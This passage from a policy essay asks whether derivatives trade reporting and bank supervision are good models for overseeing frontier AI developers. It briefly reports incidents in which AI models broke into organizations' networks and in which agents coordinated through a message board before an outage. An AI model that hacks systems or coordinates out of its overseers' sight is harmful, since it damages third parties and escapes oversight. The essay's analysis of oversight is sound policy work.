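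The White House task force's response to Anthropic's October report could discourage companies from voluntarily searching their records for past incidents. Stan reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Incidents found in old records will be old, so reports of them will look late. If officials penalize a company for the age of an incident rather than for how long it waited after finding it, the company is safest not searching.

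## Where the comparison between swaps and AI models holds and where it fails

The incidents of 2026 gave governments a reason to want better reports from AI developers, but not necessarily reports like those on swaps. The argument from swaps to AI has five premises:

1. Companies know more than anyone else about the risks they create, and outsiders bear part of the losses.
2. The companies already keep most of the records that they would have to report.
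3. A government that doesn't yet know which strict rules to write should collect evidence first.
4. Combined reports reveal dangers that nobody could see in one company's records.
5. Officials who have the reports can use them to reduce the danger.

If all five are true of AI, developers should report training runs and deployments to a central record, much as banks report swaps.

### Private knowledge, existing records and early evidence

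The premise that firms know things regulators don't holds at least as well for AI as for swaps. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information.

Buyers of credit protection can choose the seller. Du, Gadgil and colleagues (2015) studied DTCC's data on credit default swaps and found that buyers and sellers paid more attention to a dealer's credit quality when a trade would stay uncleared than when a clearing house was about to take it over. The organizations that Anthropic's models broke into in 2026 had no such choice, because they had no say in how the company ran its tests.

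But a bank signs every swap it sells, while a developer may not know what its own models have done, and even if it has a duty to report incidents, it can report only those it has found. The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July went unnoticed for about three months.

The premise that firms already keep the records they would report is true of training runs. A bank needs a record of each swap to collect its payments, and a developer needs a record of its chips and their running time to plan its work, so reporting compute would cost little. But no payment depends on a list of which internal models can use which tools. Some companies may not have such a list, so reporting internal use could require new record-keeping.

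The argument for collecting evidence first predates most AI laws. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended registration and reporting to give regulators a view of frontier development, and warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. Schuett and colleagues propose that regulators start with broad principles and close oversight, then write more specific rules as they learn.

This is a reasonable plan, but the swap reforms are not a precedent for it. In 2009 the G20 leaders promised reporting, clearing and higher capital requirements together, before anyone had the data. They added margin requirements for uncleared derivatives in 2011. Regulators later used the reports to settle details, such as how large a company's positions must be before it has to clear its trades.

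### Risks that appear only in combination

The seller with five buyers was dangerous because it could have paid any one of them but not all five. But a model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous by itself, and its developer can discover this without knowing anything about other companies' models. Each of the main incidents of 2026 involved models from a single company. AI regulators therefore seem to have little use for a repository's main benefit, which is that someone can add up the positions.

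The best reply is that at least four AI risks depend on totals or on comparisons between companies.

Many organizations may come to rely on the same model. According to a source in The Daily Record (2026), regulators are asking banks whether they have an exit strategy in case an AI vendor has a safety breach. Suppose six banks use model A to detect fraud, and each plans to switch to model B in an emergency, but B's developer has spare capacity for only two of them. An examiner looking at only one bank would find its plan sensible, but if A fails, four banks will have no replacement.

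Different models may also share a flaw. Stulz explains that a large portfolio of house insurance has almost no risk, because the insurer can diversify, while a large portfolio of credit default swaps remains risky because companies tend to default together in recessions. Models could fail together if developers trained them on the same data or on the outputs of the same older model. Suppose a company has three models check its software for malicious code, and each misses 10 percent of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss an attack is

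0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. If they have the same blind spot, it is one in ten. An office with incident reports from several developers could notice that one trick worked on all their models and warn the others. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers may break antitrust law if they share such information directly, so they need an intermediary.

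Agents from different companies could cause harm together even if each follows its instructions. Suppose ten companies' agents manage money for different clients, and each agent sells a little when prices fall. Their combined sales would push prices down further and set off more selling, as the pension funds' sales did in 2022. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls risks from such interactions very speculative and recommends waiting until people understand them better. OpenAI's agents have since coordinated through a message board, but they all belonged to one company.

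Only someone with every developer's figures can calculate the total computing power in use, or see how quickly the industry is shifting that power from serving customers to automated research. A company might think its own shift is too small to matter, even when all its competitors are doing the same.

These examples only partly answer the objection, because a list of training runs would help officials do little besides add up compute. Finding the six banks' mistake would require knowing who uses each model and what those users would switch to, which the customers know better than the developer. Finding a shared flaw would require incident reports that name the model and describe the failure. The case for a combined view is therefore stronger for deployments and incidents than for training runs, although governments have found training runs the easiest to define.

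### Adding up danger

Officials can add one bank's $10 million of protection to another's because both amounts are in dollars. The danger of AI models has no such unit, so lawmakers use training compute instead, which brings the faults of compute thresholds. Two models trained with 10²⁶ operations each are not necessarily twice as dangerous as one.

Dollar amounts don't measure the danger of swaps very well either. ISDA reports that the world's over-the-counter derivatives had a notional amount of $844.6 trillion at the end of 2025. After netting, but before collateral, the parties owed one another $3.4 trillion, or 0.4 percent of the notional amount.

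Regulators had to develop better measures after they began collecting the data. One is the CFTC's entity-netted notional, whose calculation Finadium describes. Suppose a fund has two interest rate swaps with Bank A. It will gain on a ten-year swap of $50 million if rates fall, and on a five-year swap of $80 million if rates rise. A ten-year swap gains or loses about 1.8 times as much as a five-year swap when rates change, so the first is equivalent to $90 million of five-year swaps. The notional amounts add up to $130 million, but the fund's net position is

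$90 million − $80 million = $10 million

Any firm can do this for its own swaps, but the CFTC can do it for the whole market because it has the repositories' data. AI regulators could similarly start with rough figures and work out better measures later, if the reports contained enough detail.

The comparison fails when different risks have to be converted into a common unit. Firms can calculate how much a swap gains or loses when rates move, but nobody has a formula that converts a model's skill at hacking and its skill at biology into the same unit. According to the LessWrong essay, finance and nuclear power have widely accepted measures of risk, but frontier AI does not. *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, a 2023 article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, adds that financial firms can test their models on data from past crises, while AI has no such history.

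An AI regulator could therefore add up compute, users and incidents, but would have to judge test results model by model. It couldn't calculate a single figure for the danger posed by the industry, but the records could still be useful because an official can compare two models' scores on the same hacking test.

### A few developers and their examiners

EU repositories received reports on 13.8 billion derivatives events from 184,000 parties in 2025. That was far too many for people to read, so regulators needed standard fields and software. By contrast, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. With so few models, a government could send people to study each developer closely, as it does with large banks.

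Bank examiners have much broader powers than the readers of a repository. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, they can ask for almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. There are three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, by the essay's count, so supervising them with teams of that size would take at most 120 people. If each earned the $1 million a year that Thomas estimates for a good AI engineer, salaries would total $120 million a year. Governments commonly charge banks for supervision and could charge AI companies too.

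In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes prohibiting companies from training models above a compute threshold unless they accept supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports and ask for more information when something worried them. They could learn about internal models the public didn't know about, and delay a release if they found a serious risk. Wills argues that this would let governments build expertise before writing rigid rules.

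Examiners can also respond when a company learns to fill in a form acceptably while leaving out important information. In the Hugging Face case, an examiner in regular contact with several OpenAI teams might have connected the message board that one team saw in May with the outage that other teams handled in July.

The weaknesses of this approach are familiar from finance. The Office of Thrift Supervision had the power to examine AIG's swaps and decided the risk was too small to measure. In spring 2023, regulators closed First Republic, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history in dollars not adjusted for inflation (Tarullo 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*). All three had supervisors, though INSEAD Knowledge points out that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature were too small for the Fed's strictest scrutiny.

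Examinations are also slow. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes teams of up to a dozen people who can take six to twelve weeks. Twelve people working for twelve weeks would use 144 weeks of staff time. An AI developer might replace the model before the team had finished examining it.

Examiners who spend years with one company may begin to see things its way, or hope to work there. Wills has suggested moving them to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before they take a job with a company they supervised. Wills has also suggested examining the same issue at several companies at once. Bank supervisors did more of this after 2008, when critics complained that they had studied each bank closely but missed the risks that connected the banks.

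Standard reports are worthwhile even if there are few developers, because examiners need records in a common form to compare companies. The number of developers may also grow. Epoch's middle projection is 235 models above the American threshold by 2030, and keeping a resident team of examiners at every company that develops one could be impractical. Short notices would still work, and could help a supervisor decide where to send its examiners.

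### Whether reporting made derivatives safer

The G20 reforms required clearing and margin as well as reporting to repositories. A repository cannot pay a failed dealer's debts, but clearing and margin can reduce losses directly, so a safer derivatives market would not prove that reporting had made it safer.

Reasonable evidence supports clearing. Loon and Zhong (2014), in *The impact of central clearing on counterparty risk, liquidity, and trading*, studied voluntarily cleared CDS on single borrowers. The price of protection rose around the time clearing began, which suggests that buyers would pay more for protection they could rely on. The price also became less closely related to the dealers' credit risk.

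Clearing spread much further in interest rate derivatives. The share of outstanding contracts at clearing houses rose from at least 24 percent at the end of 2008 to at least 61 percent at the end of 2016, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Review of OTC derivatives market reforms* (2017).

Clearing only one type of contract can increase what dealers owe and are owed. Suppose dealer A owes dealer B $10 million on credit default swaps (CDS) and B owes A $10 million on interest rate swaps, so the debts cancel. If the dealers clear only the CDS, A owes the clearing house $10 million and still has to collect $10 million from B. IFR's *Cross-asset class approach* reports that the economists Duffie and Zhu doubted that a clearing house for CDS alone would reduce exposures enough to justify it on those grounds. They thought it would be ideal to clear CDS and interest rate swaps together.

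Collateral increased too. Initial margin on uncleared derivatives rose from about 0.03 percent of the notional amount in 2012 to between 0.12 and 0.16 percent in 2024, according to the *Review of the implementation of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2025) by the Basel Committee and IOSCO, which bring together the world's bank and securities regulators. For €10 million of contracts, margin rose from about €3,000 to between €12,000 and €16,000, below the €50,000 or so that regulators had expected.

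The review warns that the two samples are not fully comparable, and the new rules did not cause every increase in collateral. The Financial Stability Board found that collateral already covered about 61 percent of global banks' derivatives exposures at the end of 2014, up from 36 percent in 2007, but the margin rules did not start until 2016.

Margin rules may also be too weak for some clients. The Risk.net article *Would margin rules have checked Archegos?* notes that the method regulators prescribe lets an investor take equity swap positions worth six times its money, which is about where ESMA put Archegos's leverage. But that limit implies margin of about 17 percent, more than twice the 7.5 percent average to which Credit Suisse had let Archegos's margin fall.

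There is much less evidence for the benefits of reporting than for those of clearing and collateral. The Financial Stability Board credited clearing and collateral with reducing risk, and reporting mainly with giving authorities a better view of the market. Many authorities still had trouble using the data. For their 2025 review, the Basel Committee and IOSCO sent banks a voluntary questionnaire, even though repositories had been collecting derivatives data for more than a decade.

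The best evidence that disclosure can work without other rules comes from hedge funds. The Dodd-Frank Act created a group of funds that had to disclose information but faced no government inspections or compliance requirements. Honigsberg (2019), in *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance*, found that disclosure alone reduced misreporting in this group. Fund staff said the disclosures led them to change how they ran the funds, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure Rules on Hedge Fund Governance*. An AI developer might similarly tighten its controls if it had to describe them every quarter. But the funds' filings were public, so investors could react to them, and more honest reporting does not necessarily reduce risk.

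Supporters of reporting can reply that the other reforms depend on it. Regulators use repository data to check whether firms clear their trades and exchange margin, and Du and colleagues used similar data to study the effects of clearing. This is a good argument for swaps, where officials have rules to enforce, but it is weaker for AI in places where a government can require a report without being able to restrict a dangerous model.

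AI has no exact equivalent of margin. The closest might be insurance, which would pay for damage afterward, or limits on what a model can access, which would prevent some of it. Experience with derivatives gives little reason to expect that reports alone could replace either.

### Trade secrets and national security

Stolen data on a bank's swaps loses value as the bank's positions change, but a thief who copies a model's weights can use them for years. A government may also want to keep the results of hacking tests from foreign states and most of its own officials. Wills warns that supervisors with access to such information could become targets for hackers.

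A basic record, like the shared index described earlier, doesn't need to include most of these secrets. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that supervisors would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. It proposes that supervisors do any detailed study of a model's internal workings at the company's offices, so that they never take away a copy of the weights.

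National security is also a reason to report, because a government that wants to protect its networks has to know which companies have models that can break into them. Security concerns therefore justify keeping the details in fewer places, but not leaving officials unaware that a model exists. Secrecy does make it hard for the public to tell whether a supervisor has become too lenient.

### Other lessons from finance

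Some writers who draw lessons for AI from finance focus more on institutions than on data. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, for example, proposes a government-supervised industry body like FINRA.

An INSEAD Knowledge article argues that technology companies need outside oversight because even good risk management inside each company can miss dangers to the whole system. It also recommends giving independent experts inside each company the authority to question how the company uses AI. The article suggests stress tests and backup systems for the largest companies, but warns that a small firm could create a serious risk by using AI in critical infrastructure. A register limited to frontier developers would leave out that firm.

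The most useful comparison in the INSEAD Knowledge article concerns time. Large banks must hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of a crisis, which gives governments time to coordinate a response. According to the article, governments would have at most a day to respond to a serious AI crisis, so they should agree on procedures beforehand. On that timescale, the one-day deadline for reporting a swap would be too long, and a quarterly summary would be useless.

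Bank rules also suggest a remedy that doesn't depend on faster reports. If the six banks in the earlier example had to show that they could work for a week without any outside model, officials would have a week to find them another supplier.

### The features that carry over

The main features of trade reporting fit AI unevenly.

| Feature of trade reporting | Does it suit AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
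| A report at the start, then updates | Yes, for training runs and major changes in use | The developer knows the date and can correct its estimates |
| Common codes for firms and products | Yes | Officials must be able to tell whether two reports concern the same model |
| Confidential details and public totals | Partly | With so few developers, a total may reveal one company's figures |
| A second report from the other party | Only sometimes | A cloud provider, tester or victim may have a record, but an internal model has no counterparty |
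| Netting | No | A safe model doesn't cancel the danger of another model |
| Daily valuation | No | Danger has no market price |
| Automatic processing of every event | Not for training runs, but perhaps for agents' activity | Officials can read 30 notices but not hundreds of millions of log entries |

When a swap ends, the repository removes it from the list of open contracts. A developer can withdraw a model from service, but anyone with a copy of the weights can keep running it, so a register of AI models would have to keep the model's entry open and record who still has the weights.
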